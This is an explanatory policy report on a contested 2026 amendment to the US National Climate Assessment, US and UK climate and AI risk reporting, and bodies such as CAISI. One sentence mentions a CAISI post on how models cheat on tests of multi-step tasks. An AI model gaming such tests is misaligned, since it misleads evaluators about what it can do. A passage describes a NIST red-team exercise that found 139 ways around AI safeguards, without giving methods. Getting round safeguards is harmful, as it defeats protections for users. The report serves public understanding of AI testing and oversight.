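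Either rule would be unusual in an assessment. USGCRP's reports have not recommended policy, and section 106 of the 1990 Act requires analysis, not instructions to agencies. If agencies obeyed the amendment, they would do so because the White House told them to.

The administration's stated basis is an executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which tells agencies to avoid "highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions in decision making". Officials argue that an assessment conflicts with the order if it presents the effects of implausible pathways "as ordinary planning futures". The Energy Department panel's earlier draft, *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, had already claimed that NCA5 violated the order. But the president signed the order 18 months after NCA5 came out, so its authors could not have followed it. The words officials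 quote are also about decision making, and NCA5 made no decisions. The order is a reason to change how agencies use the report now, but a poor reason to call the 2023 text defective.

### After the comments closed

The public had 15 days to comment, until 9 September. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026), officials also set a word limit and said they would not respond to comments. About 100 comments arrived. The CO2 Coalition, a group that considers carbon dioxide emissions good for the planet, wrote in support of the amendment, and a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to oppose it. The day after the deadline, the comments were not yet public and it was unclear when the administration would decide. Officials do not seem to have adopted or withdrawn the amendment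 since.

The Trump administration has kept making the argument behind the proposal. In November 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had withdrawn its science on extreme outcomes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar claim in the Wall Street Journal the same day. Dir.bg's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian news report, calls both claims false.

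There is little sign of a formal plan for NCA6. The Biden administration had begun work on it with NOAA's *Availability for Public Comment on NCA6 Draft Prospectus* (2024), a Federal Register notice that asked for comments on the outline, authors and technical inputs. On 29 June 2026, Wielicki asked his followers on X what they would like NCA6 to include. Eos describes the Energy Department panel's former members as already working on it, which goes further than Judith Curry, one of the five, has said. When the amendment came out, less than 15 months remained before the legal deadline of 14 November 2027.

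### The case against RCP8.5

The amendment's central premise has good support. ScenarioMIP, the group that designs the emissions pathways used in climate models, published its plan for the next generation of models on 7 April 2026. It concluded that the SSP5-8.5 pathway "has become implausible", according to Hoodline's *Scientists Kill Doomsday Climate Scenario as Washington Sweats the Fallout* (2026). The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to the growth of renewable energy, climate policies and actual emissions trends. Trump and Lutnick exaggerated what had happened and named the wrong body, since ScenarioMIP is a modelling project and not the IPCC.

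Wielicki told Olohan that very high pathways began as stress tests for climate models and then became "the business as usual idea", the future officials expected to plan for. He also said, without giving a count, that many NCA5 chapters rely on these pathways for a large share of their statements about impacts, perhaps most. Wheeler, who runs the CO2 Coalition, makes the same complaint on its behalf in *Why Net-Zero Policies Risk Greater Human Catastrophe Than Carbon Dioxide*.

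The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2021) raised this objection before the administration's second term, in a critique of the fourth edition. It argued that assuming unrealistic emissions exaggerates the benefits of cutting emissions as well as the harm from warming. Economists often estimate those benefits by subtracting the damage in a low-emissions pathway from the damage in a high-emissions one. If the world was never likely to follow the high pathway, part of the estimated benefit would have occurred anyway.

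Robert Kopp, one of the dismissed NCA6 authors, accepts much of this in a public comment addressed to Wielicki, *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026). He agrees that RCP8.5 is not a central case and explains that it never was one. Its designers matched it to the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by September 2007. Modellers later gave SSP5-8.5 the same level of forcing (the extra energy the Earth gains) so they could compare new results with old ones.

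For current odds, Kopp cites the Resources for the Future Socioeconomic Projections, which attach probabilities to future emissions. They give a median forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1. The chance of exceeding 8.5 is 0.5%, or one in 200. Set beside NCA5's five labels, the projections look like this:

| NCA5's label | Pathways | Position in the projections for 2100 |
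|---|---|---|
| Very High | RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 | 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5 |
| High | RCP6.0, SSP3-7.0 | Above the median |
| Intermediate | RCP4.5, SSP2-4.5 | A little below the median |
| Low | RCP2.6, SSP1-2.6 | 1% chance of falling below 2.6 |
| Very Low | SSP1-1.9 | Less likely than Very High, according to Kopp |

If a pathway needs a caveat because it is improbable, the Very Low pathway needs one too. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that officials proposed none for it. Such a caveat could matter even if, as the administration could answer, nobody accuses agencies of planning for very low emissions. An agency that did so might build a sea wall too low, which could cost far more than building one higher than necessary.

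### Why an unlikely pathway may still be useful

Kopp mainly disputes the claim that very high pathways are "not policy relevant". People who design flood defences or run financial stress tests routinely consider outcomes they do not expect, because a rare disaster can be expensive enough to justify preparing for it. Wielicki's own description of the pathways as stress tests supports this view more than it supports banning them.

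Planners would waste a great deal of money if they designed every road and power line for a one-in-200 outcome. Olohan's article mentions "infrastructure misallocation" but gives no example of a project that an agency overbuilt. The risk of overspending is a reason to give planners the odds along with the projection, but it doesn't justify keeping the projection out of official documents, because planners also need to know how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

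Climate modellers also use very high emissions scenarios to study the effects of a given amount of warming, whether or not they expect those emissions to occur. For example, they run a model until it passes 3°C of warming, then study heat and rainfall in the simulated years around that point. The result describes a world 3°C warmer than before industrialisation, whichever emissions pathway leads there. Stronger forcing brings more models to the higher temperatures before their simulations end, so researchers have more results to compare. NCA5 reports effects at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4°C using this method. The Rhodium Climate Outlook of 2025, which Kopp cites, projects warming of 2.0 to 3.9°C by 2100 under current trends, with a median of 2.8°C. The 3°C results are therefore close to the middle of that range, and the 4°C results are just above the top. If agencies put a disclaimer on every finding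 that used very high emissions runs, they could label a quite likely outcome implausible.

Economists use the same simulations to estimate how quickly damage grows as temperatures rise, especially at high levels of warming, where it may accelerate. Kopp adds that standard climate models leave out some processes that would release more carbon, such as permafrost thaw and Amazon dieback, and that even more complete models include them only partly. If those processes are strong, moderate emissions could produce more forcing than the projections suggest. He also criticises the amendment for neglecting longer time horizons. The Act requires projections of trends up to 100 years ahead, which means 2123 for a report published in 2023.

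These arguments are strongest for findings tied to a level of warming. They are weaker for findings tied to a date, such as a loss by 2090 under RCP8.5, because, according to the projections, emissions are very unlikely to produce that much forcing by then. The amendment would be easier to defend if it applied only to such dated figures and had agencies state how likely they are.

The attorneys general argue that the administration is doing everything it can to make the worst-case projections come true. It has slowed offshore wind and promoted oil and gas, and climate policy is one reason scientists now consider RCP8.5 implausible. But global emissions also depend on other countries and on the price of renewable energy, so a change in US policy alone is unlikely to make RCP8.5 plausible again.

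### How NCA5 presented the scenario

NCA5 labeled RCP8.5 "Very High", placed two pathways between it and the low end, and did not call it an expected future. Kopp notes that the amendment repeatedly calls RCP8.5 a "high" scenario, a label that NCA5 reserves for RCP6.0 and SSP3-7.0. The National Academies judged the labels in NCA5's draft better than those in earlier assessments because terms such as "intermediate" and "very high" gave readers a better idea of how likely each pathway was.

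Wielicki's complaint fits the fourth edition better. In its memo on that edition's scenarios, USGCRP (2015) treated RCP4.5 as the low end, but the median of the projections Kopp cites is only slightly above it. A reader who assumed the truth lay halfway between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 would have expected far too much warming.

The claim that NCA5 treated RCP8.5 as the expected future is wrong about the report's labels but partly right about the impression that some passages leave. The National Academies asked for consistent use of the new labels outside the introductory chapters, which implies that the draft used them inconsistently. As the Energy Department panel noted, a few passages in the published report give a figure only for RCP8.5. The label "very high" also describes the amount of emissions but not how likely they are. A city engineer could read the scenario as one of five reasonable possibilities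 and never learn that its odds are about one in 200.

### The amendment's procedure and the information-quality rules

The table compares what the peer-review bulletin under the Information Quality Act requires with how officials handled NCA5 and the amendment. Most of the details about the amendment come from the attorneys general who oppose it.

| Step | NCA5 | 2026 amendment | Peer-review bulletin |
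|---|---|---|---|
| Names | About 500 authors, listed by chapter | No authors or reviewers named | Agency must publish reviewers' names |
| Independent review | National Academies committee and a second panel | No sign of any | Required |
| Public comment on the draft | Nearly 12 weeks | 15 days, with a word limit | "Whenever feasible and appropriate" |
| Replies to the public | To every comment | None | Not required |
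| Political control | Appointees barred from writing, reviewing or clearing the text | Programme under a Trump appointee within the White House science office | Reviewers must be independent of the sponsoring agency |

The lack of peer review is the most serious of these problems. The amendment probably counts as highly influential by the criteria that Crimmins and colleagues list, because it is controversial and sets a precedent. Officials cannot call a pathway implausible without making a scientific judgement, so the government would struggle to argue that the amendment is only guidance on how to use a report. Officials could still arrange a review before adopting the text, so they may not have broken the bulletin's rules yet. A reviewer would probably have caught the confusion between "high" and "very high".

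The 15-day period, the word limit and the refusal to reply depart from custom but probably break no rule. In 2022 NOAA promised in *Availability for Public Comment on the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* that, after the comments closed, the draft would be revised, reviewed again and given final clearance by federal agencies. The judge in the 2007 case held that she could not enforce that kind of promise. Bonta's office contrasts the 15 days with the report's 2,000 pages, which exaggerates the burden because the amendment concerns one group of scenarios. Commenters still had to find where those scenarios affect the findings.

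The attorneys general also object that the amendment names no author and appears to be AI-generated. Their announcement gives no examples of apparent AI writing. The bulletin's main requirements, which date from 2004, cover reviewers, not drafting tools, so the important question is whether a qualified person checked the text, and nobody outside the government can tell. *Scenarios and Datasets* (Basile, Crimmins and colleagues, 2023), the NCA5 appendix on the same subject, names five authors and a review editor.

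Several critics think changing a finished report is wrong in itself. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists called it "unprecedented" in the Los Angeles Times and complained that officials had not consulted NCA5's authors. In 2003 the White House science office attached a disclaimer to the first assessment, which is a partial precedent, but the disclaimer concerned quality guidelines rather than the plausibility of particular findings. USGCRP also corrected errors in NCA5 after publication, but a judgement scientists reached in 2026 does not make the 2023 text an error. Kopp would leave the question to NCA6, whose authors could weigh the new research and submit their conclusions to review. If independent scientists reviewed it first, a dated note beside the original text would be quicker and would tell readers what had changed.

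Five former leaders of the programme, including Virginia Burkett and Michael Kuperberg, raise a related objection in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026). They write that nobody told NCA5's authors which science to consider. Central direction is not new, since the 2015 memo shows that the programme chose the main scenarios for the fourth edition. But it chose them before the authors wrote, and it did not tell agencies to disregard results after publication.

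The opponents would have trouble enforcing any of this. The White House budget office interprets the bulletin, and the 2003 settlement left open whether outsiders can sue under the Information Quality Act. The attorneys general therefore argue that the changes would be arbitrary, and so unlawful, if officials adopt them and agencies then rely on them. A state that lost flood-protection funding because an agency followed the amendment would have a concrete injury and a final decision to challenge. It could then ask a judge to examine the reasoning behind the amendment.

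### Whether a mandate can be captured

Supporters of the assessment have usually treated the 1990 Act as its main protection, but the White House now cites the Act's mandate as a reason for putting Wielicki in charge. Green notes in *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science* that the administration could have opted out of the assessment but instead appointed someone who rejects its conclusions to oversee it. Officials had raised a similar option at the 2018 Situation Room meeting.

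The Act does not rule out such a plan, because a short report by a few sceptics could meet its terms if it discussed uncertainty and addressed each of the eight subjects. The report would have the same name and recipients as the earlier editions, so readers might assume that hundreds of scientists had worked on it.

An administration can publish a report it likes without a legal mandate. The Energy Department commissioned one in 2025 without a mandate, so repealing the 1990 Act would not have prevented it. The Act's mandate lets officials use an established title and claim to be fulfilling a duty. But without the mandate, Trump could have ended the assessment as easily as he ended the National Nature Assessment.

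Other rules limit what Wielicki can do with the sixth edition. If he relies on outside authors as a group, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would apply to them, as it did to the Energy Department's panel. The peer-review bulletin would apply to the draft. Other agencies' consent helped protect the text in 2018, but it is a weaker safeguard when the president's appointees run those agencies and career staff have less support.

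The White House and the Texas Public Policy Foundation would reply that their opponents captured the assessment long ago. They can point out that officials under earlier presidents also chose the scenarios, the chapters and who led the authors. But those officials published the National Academies' criticisms of NCA5 and the authors' answers, so a sceptic can check that record for bias, which nobody can yet do for the amendment.

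Political capture of the assessment also changes what a lawsuit could achieve. The groups that won their lawsuit in 2007 forced the administration to publish an assessment that career scientists had helped write. If NCA6 is late and groups sue after 14 November 2027, they would be asking a judge to make the administration deliver Wielicki's edition.

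## AI risk reports of the US federal government

The United States has no recurring national report on the risks of AI. It came closest under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required federal agencies to assess every year how AI might endanger critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this alone because no act of Congress required the assessments, as was also the case with the National Nature Assessment.

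The other federal reports that deal with AI risk are narrower, occasional or unfinished:

| Report | Authority | How often | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' assessments of AI in critical infrastructure | Executive Order 14110 | Yearly | Duty ended in January 2025 |
| National AI Advisory Committee's report | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | At least every three years | Law in force; committee's status unclear |
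| Intelligence agencies' worldwide threat assessment | Act of Congress | Yearly | Still required; AI is one subject among many |
| CAISI's tests of AI models | Commerce Department's choice | No schedule | CAISI has stopped publishing them |
| Risk report by the president's science and technology advisers | President's request | Once | Commissioned |
| "Super Intelligence Force" report | President's decision | Once | Due around February 2027 |

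### What Executive Order 14110 required

According to its entry in AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied mainly to the government and is now defunct. It gave agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to send the Department of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of using AI in that infrastructure, and required them to repeat the assessment at least once a year. It did not require anyone to publish these assessments.

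The first round of assessments was weak. GAO reported in December 2024 that none of them fully measured the level of risk, meaning both how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Homeland Security had not properly asked for this in its guidance. A second round might have been better, but Trump revoked the order a month after GAO's report.

The order also required one-time reports. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department had to report on powerful models that anyone can download. Both departments published their reports in 2024, and the revocation of the order did not withdraw them.

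Companies training the most powerful models also had to tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. This information went to officials, not the public. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the armed forces, and critics reasonably doubted that Congress had meant it for this purpose.

Trump objected that the order burdened companies and slowed innovation. That is a coherent reason for ending the company reports, but the infrastructure assessments placed no duty on companies. He ended the assessments because they were in the same document as rules he disliked. Agencies can still assess these risks but no longer have to.

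### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

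In autumn 2026, CAISI officially changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

No act of Congress creates the centre under any of these names. The National AI Initiative Act assigns NIST work on AI, including a framework for managing its risks, but lets the Commerce Department decide how to organise that work. A commerce secretary can therefore rename, shrink or close CAISI without any change in the law.

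*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press article published in La Nación in November 2026, describes a weak organisation. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has lost staff. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

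The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a 12 October report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would answer to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. OSTP also oversees the climate research programme, so Kratsios would have authority over the government's assessments of both climate change and AI.

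A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Supporters also expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which would help such a small centre. Critics fear that political officials will soften findings that embarrass AI companies. CAISI does not appear to have a rule like the one that kept political appointees away from NCA5's text. Officials might find it hard to refuse requests from AI policymakers they work beside.

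### What CAISI has published and withheld

In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The result suited the administration but may well be correct. A testing body can still mislead readers with accurate reports if it mostly publishes the failings of foreign rivals.

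CAISI's research blog also covers testing methods, such as competitions to find security flaws in AI systems, and a December 2025 post describes how models cheat on tests of multi-step tasks. This work helps other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how dangerous a particular model is.

By August 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress asked why, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Officials may have had a good reason to withhold the reports. For example, a report on a model's ability to help with hacking could help hackers, and companies that let CAISI test unreleased models want to protect their secrets. But CAISI had published such tests before, so neither concern explains why it stopped publishing them entirely.

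The White House also decided not to publish its method for reviewing new models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on promoting AI and protecting computer systems from attack (summarised in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order led to a framework under which companies may submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three days later Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies chosen to take part would learn the details.

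Secrecy can keep a test useful, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. That is a reason to withhold the test questions, but not the rules on who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked on 9 September for the framework's release and objected to a confidential process that gives the government early access to new models. Semafor pointed out that companies that officials did not brief have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not seen.

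### The unpublished NIST study

In August 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had completed a study of weaknesses in AI systems but never released it. This is the closest AI parallel so far to the withholding of a climate report, although the study tested particular products, not national risks.

The study came from a two-day exercise in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 AI researchers took part, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. They worked in "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its flaws. NIST organised the event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that promotes AI testing, as part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

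NIST designed ARIA with three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions. By following the same tasks through all three levels, NIST hoped to connect a system's abilities to its effects on people.

The teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Without the report, readers do not know how serious each one was, how reliably it worked or whether the developers have fixed it. WIRED also reported that some participants found parts of NIST's risk framework too vague to use in this kind of test. Publishing that finding would have helped NIST and the companies that follow its framework without helping attackers.

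People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST held back several AI documents, including this one, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials withheld the study while Biden was still president, without an order from the new administration. The fear had some basis, since in July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which the red teams had used. But The Decoder notes that the new federal guidelines also call for this kind of testing, so Trump's officials might not have objected to the exercise itself.

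The political motive remains unproven, because WIRED's sources were anonymous and no email or memo showing a decision to withhold the report has become public. NIST might also have worried about publicising flaws before developers could fix them, or the change of administration might have interrupted its review.

NIST's other publications do not settle the matter. It released Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report on a separate ARIA pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Its release makes it unlikely that officials wanted to hide the whole programme. But the pilot's scenarios included a meal planner and an application that had to avoid television spoilers, so its results were much less likely to embarrass anyone. Researchers have also described the Arlington exercise and some of its findings in academic work, without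 naming the government partner.

Unlike the climate assessment, the Arlington study had no legal deadline or public draft, so outsiders would not have known it was unpublished if people had not talked to a reporter.

### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Congress has required some recurring reports on AI. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). It coordinates federal AI research much as the 1990 Act coordinates climate research, with an interagency committee and an office inside OSTP. Unlike the 1990 Act, it ends its programme ten years after becoming law.

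The Act created the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the president. The committee must report to the president and Congress within a year of the Act and at least every three years after that. Its subjects include American competitiveness, the workforce, the state of the science, and whether the federal programme deals adequately with safety, security and ethics. The committee could meet this requirement with a few pages on risk. Section 106 of the 1990 Act is much more demanding, because it has eight required subjects.

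The committee's first report came out in May 2023, 16 months late. The next was due by May 2026, but none seems to have appeared, unless one of the committee's later papers counts. It is unclear whether the committee still meets. It should still legally exist, because the Act exempts it from the rule that ends most advisory committees after two years unless officials renew them. But the Act can't ensure that officials appoint members or call meetings. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers across the government since Trump took office.

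The Act also requires the interagency committee to update its strategic plan for AI research at least every three years and to report its spending to Congress every year. These duties are closer to administration than to risk assessment. Congress also used the Act to commission a study of AI and jobs from the National Academies, which completed it in 2024. The study was required by law and written by independent authors, but Congress asked for it only once.

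A January hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) treats the Act as current law. It also describes a December 2024 report by a House task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, that made 66 findings and 89 recommendations on AI policy. The White House had no say over that report's text or release date. But a task force of politicians is a poor substitute for a scientific assessment, and the House has no duty to produce another report.

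The annual threat assessment from the Director of National Intelligence has the strongest legal basis of the recurring reports that mention AI. Congress requires an unclassified version, so the public can read it. But it concentrates on foreign threats and treats AI mainly as a tool that rival countries and criminals may use. An accident caused by an American company's model falls largely outside its scope.

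### Bills in Congress

A few bills would require the government to assess AI risks. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require Homeland Security to report to Congress every year for five years on how terrorist groups use generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and have it advise Congress on regulation. Neither bill seems to have become law by December 2026, and neither would produce a general assessment comparable to the National Climate Assessment.

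Congress has given more attention to establishing CAISI in law. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would do this and authorise funding for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill, co-written by Obernolte, before Democrats take over the House on 3 January 2027. The bill would establish CAISI within the Commerce Department and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget.

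A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself require the centre to publish anything. Lawmakers who want public findings would have to add a duty to publish and a deadline. Any sum the statute authorised would be only a ceiling, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

The bill most likely to require more disclosure is the FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers companies' risk management and evaluation by outside parties, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new AI systems. Obernolte had not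 agreed to the changes.

Companies would write these incident reports, and somebody would still have to analyse them to produce an assessment. The reports would provide some of the data that a national assessment needs and only the companies have. Government testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission.

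The main dispute over federal AI legislation is how far it should override state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June that would have overridden them for three years and written existing federal programmes into law. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Some states already require AI companies to publish safety documents, and a broad federal override could remove those requirements without replacing them.

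Smaller efforts would add little to risk reporting. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill from 22 October that would direct NIST to publish voluntary standards for protecting AI models from theft and using AI to defend infrastructure. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress.

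None of these efforts had produced a national reporting duty by the start of December 2026. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and incoming committee leaders have promised investigations. They could subpoena CAISI's unpublished tests, which would be quicker than passing a law. A law creating a reporting duty would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

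### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

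The auditors and internal teams report to the board committee. The Accord does not require anyone to publish those reports or send them to the government, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies' audits might not be comparable even if they were published. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

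On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force has 120 days to write a report, which would make it due on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

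Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the Force will examine risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biological threats, civil liberties and the harm that excessive regulation might do. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. This scope is as broad as a national risk report's, and it is fair to include the harm from regulation in a paper meant to guide policy.

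The Force will submit its report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the reported charter includes no commitment to publish it. Its members are senior officials, including Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so the people who make AI policy will also judge the risks it creates. Only one report is due, although the charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

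Trump has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council is more likely to produce a public document because it is an outside advisory body and normally publishes its reports. Its independence is questionable because the president chooses its members, who include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI tsar until recently. The request does not provide for later editions.

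### General laws and their security exemptions

The general laws that applied to the climate assessment also cover much of the government's work on AI. These laws mostly regulate how officials publish or take advice, and do not require them to assess anything.

| Law | Bodies covered | Main gap | Security exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Quality Act | NIST, including CAISI | Applies only to information that officials publish | The peer-review bulletin exempts some national-security information if review would interfere with secrecy or speed |
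| Federal Advisory Committee Act | National AI Advisory Committee and the president's science and technology advisers | Groups made up of federal employees | Committees may close meetings on classified matters; the Director of National Intelligence can exempt some committees |
| Freedom of Information Act | NIST, CAISI and OSTP | The president's immediate staff | Agencies may withhold classified records |

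If CAISI published a national assessment, the peer-review bulletin's strictest rules would probably apply to it. But these rules do not apply to a report that officials do not release. They may also discourage publication slightly, because a published report could be challenged with a petition like the one the Competitive Enterprise Institute filed against the first climate assessment.

The Advisory Committee Act may not cover the Super Intelligence Force, even though Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are listed as external participants. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders without a vote or a veto do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee. The Energy Department's climate panel was easier to challenge because all five members came from outside the government. Clayton might have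 a second defence, because the Act lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he decides that national security prevents it from complying.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that often criticises government secrecy, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and a senior Pentagon official in charge frames AI safety as a security matter. He fears this will favour secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous. But a security agency can report on dangerous subjects without giving away the details, as the intelligence agencies already do in their unclassified annual threat assessment.

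Journalists and researchers can use the Freedom of Information Act to request CAISI's unpublished tests and the NIST study. Besides classified material, agencies may withhold internal drafts and business information that companies gave them in confidence, and CAISI's test results could contain both. Moving CAISI's officials under Kratsios would not by itself exempt their records from the Act, because courts have treated the White House science office as an agency under that law since 1971. The Force's report is harder to obtain because the copy that goes to Trump and Wiles will be a presidential record, which the public cannot request until five years after Trump leaves office, in January 2034 if he serves his full term.

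## AI and climate risk reports in the United Kingdom

British law requires the government to report to Parliament on the country's climate risks every five years, after an independent committee has given advice. No law requires a report on AI risks. The government published one in December 2025, using tests by its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and ministers can decide whether to publish another.

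### The five-yearly climate risk assessment

Part 4 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* sets out a cycle of four steps:

1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body that the Act created, advises the minister on the assessment at least six months before it is due. The committee must publish this advice as soon as it reasonably can.
2. The minister takes the advice into account and lays an assessment of the risks before Parliament, no later than five years after the previous one.
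3. The minister then lays a programme of objectives, policies and timescales for dealing with those risks. According to the Climate Change Committee, this programme covers England only.
4. The committee reports every second year on whether the government is carrying out the programme.

The US Global Change Research Act of 1990 has an equivalent only for the second step, and it doesn't require the report to be published, whereas anyone can read a report laid before Parliament. The lack of an equivalent to the committee's advice is an even bigger difference, because if a British minister softened the official assessment, the advice the committee had to publish would contradict it.

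The *UK climate change risk assessment 2017* (2017) presents the UK government's own views, which draw mainly on an evidence report from the committee's specialists. The specialists had named six areas that needed urgent action. Ministers took a more optimistic view of one of them, the risk to food supplies, and readers could compare the two documents.

The Act leaves ministers some discretion. They must consider the committee's advice but need not follow it, and ministers in London and the devolved governments appoint the committee's members. The minister can also postpone an assessment by publishing the reasons and a new date, and the Act doesn't limit the delay. This is still stricter than the American law, which doesn't require reasons for a delay.

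The government laid its first three assessments before Parliament in January 2012, January 2017 and January 2022, all on time. Almost every American edition has been late, though the British government has five years for each report instead of four. The fourth British assessment is due by mid-January 2027, and the committee had to give its advice six months earlier, by mid-July 2026.

### Proposals to repeal the Act

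In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next general election. She objected to the Act's emissions targets, which she blamed for higher energy costs, rather than to the risk assessment. Reform UK, which was then leading the opinion polls, also opposes the country's net-zero target. The assessment is in a separate part of the Act from the targets, so a future government could abolish the targets and keep the assessment. A full repeal would remove both the assessment and the committee.

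The British duty is stronger than the American one while it lasts, but it is easier to abolish. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law if it is determined to, while an American president needs both houses of Congress to agree. Repeal would still take a bill, debates and recorded votes, whereas the Trump administration was able to dismiss the sixth assessment's authors with just an email.

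### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced AI models since November 2023, often before companies release them. For two years it shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first general account of these results on 18 December 2025.

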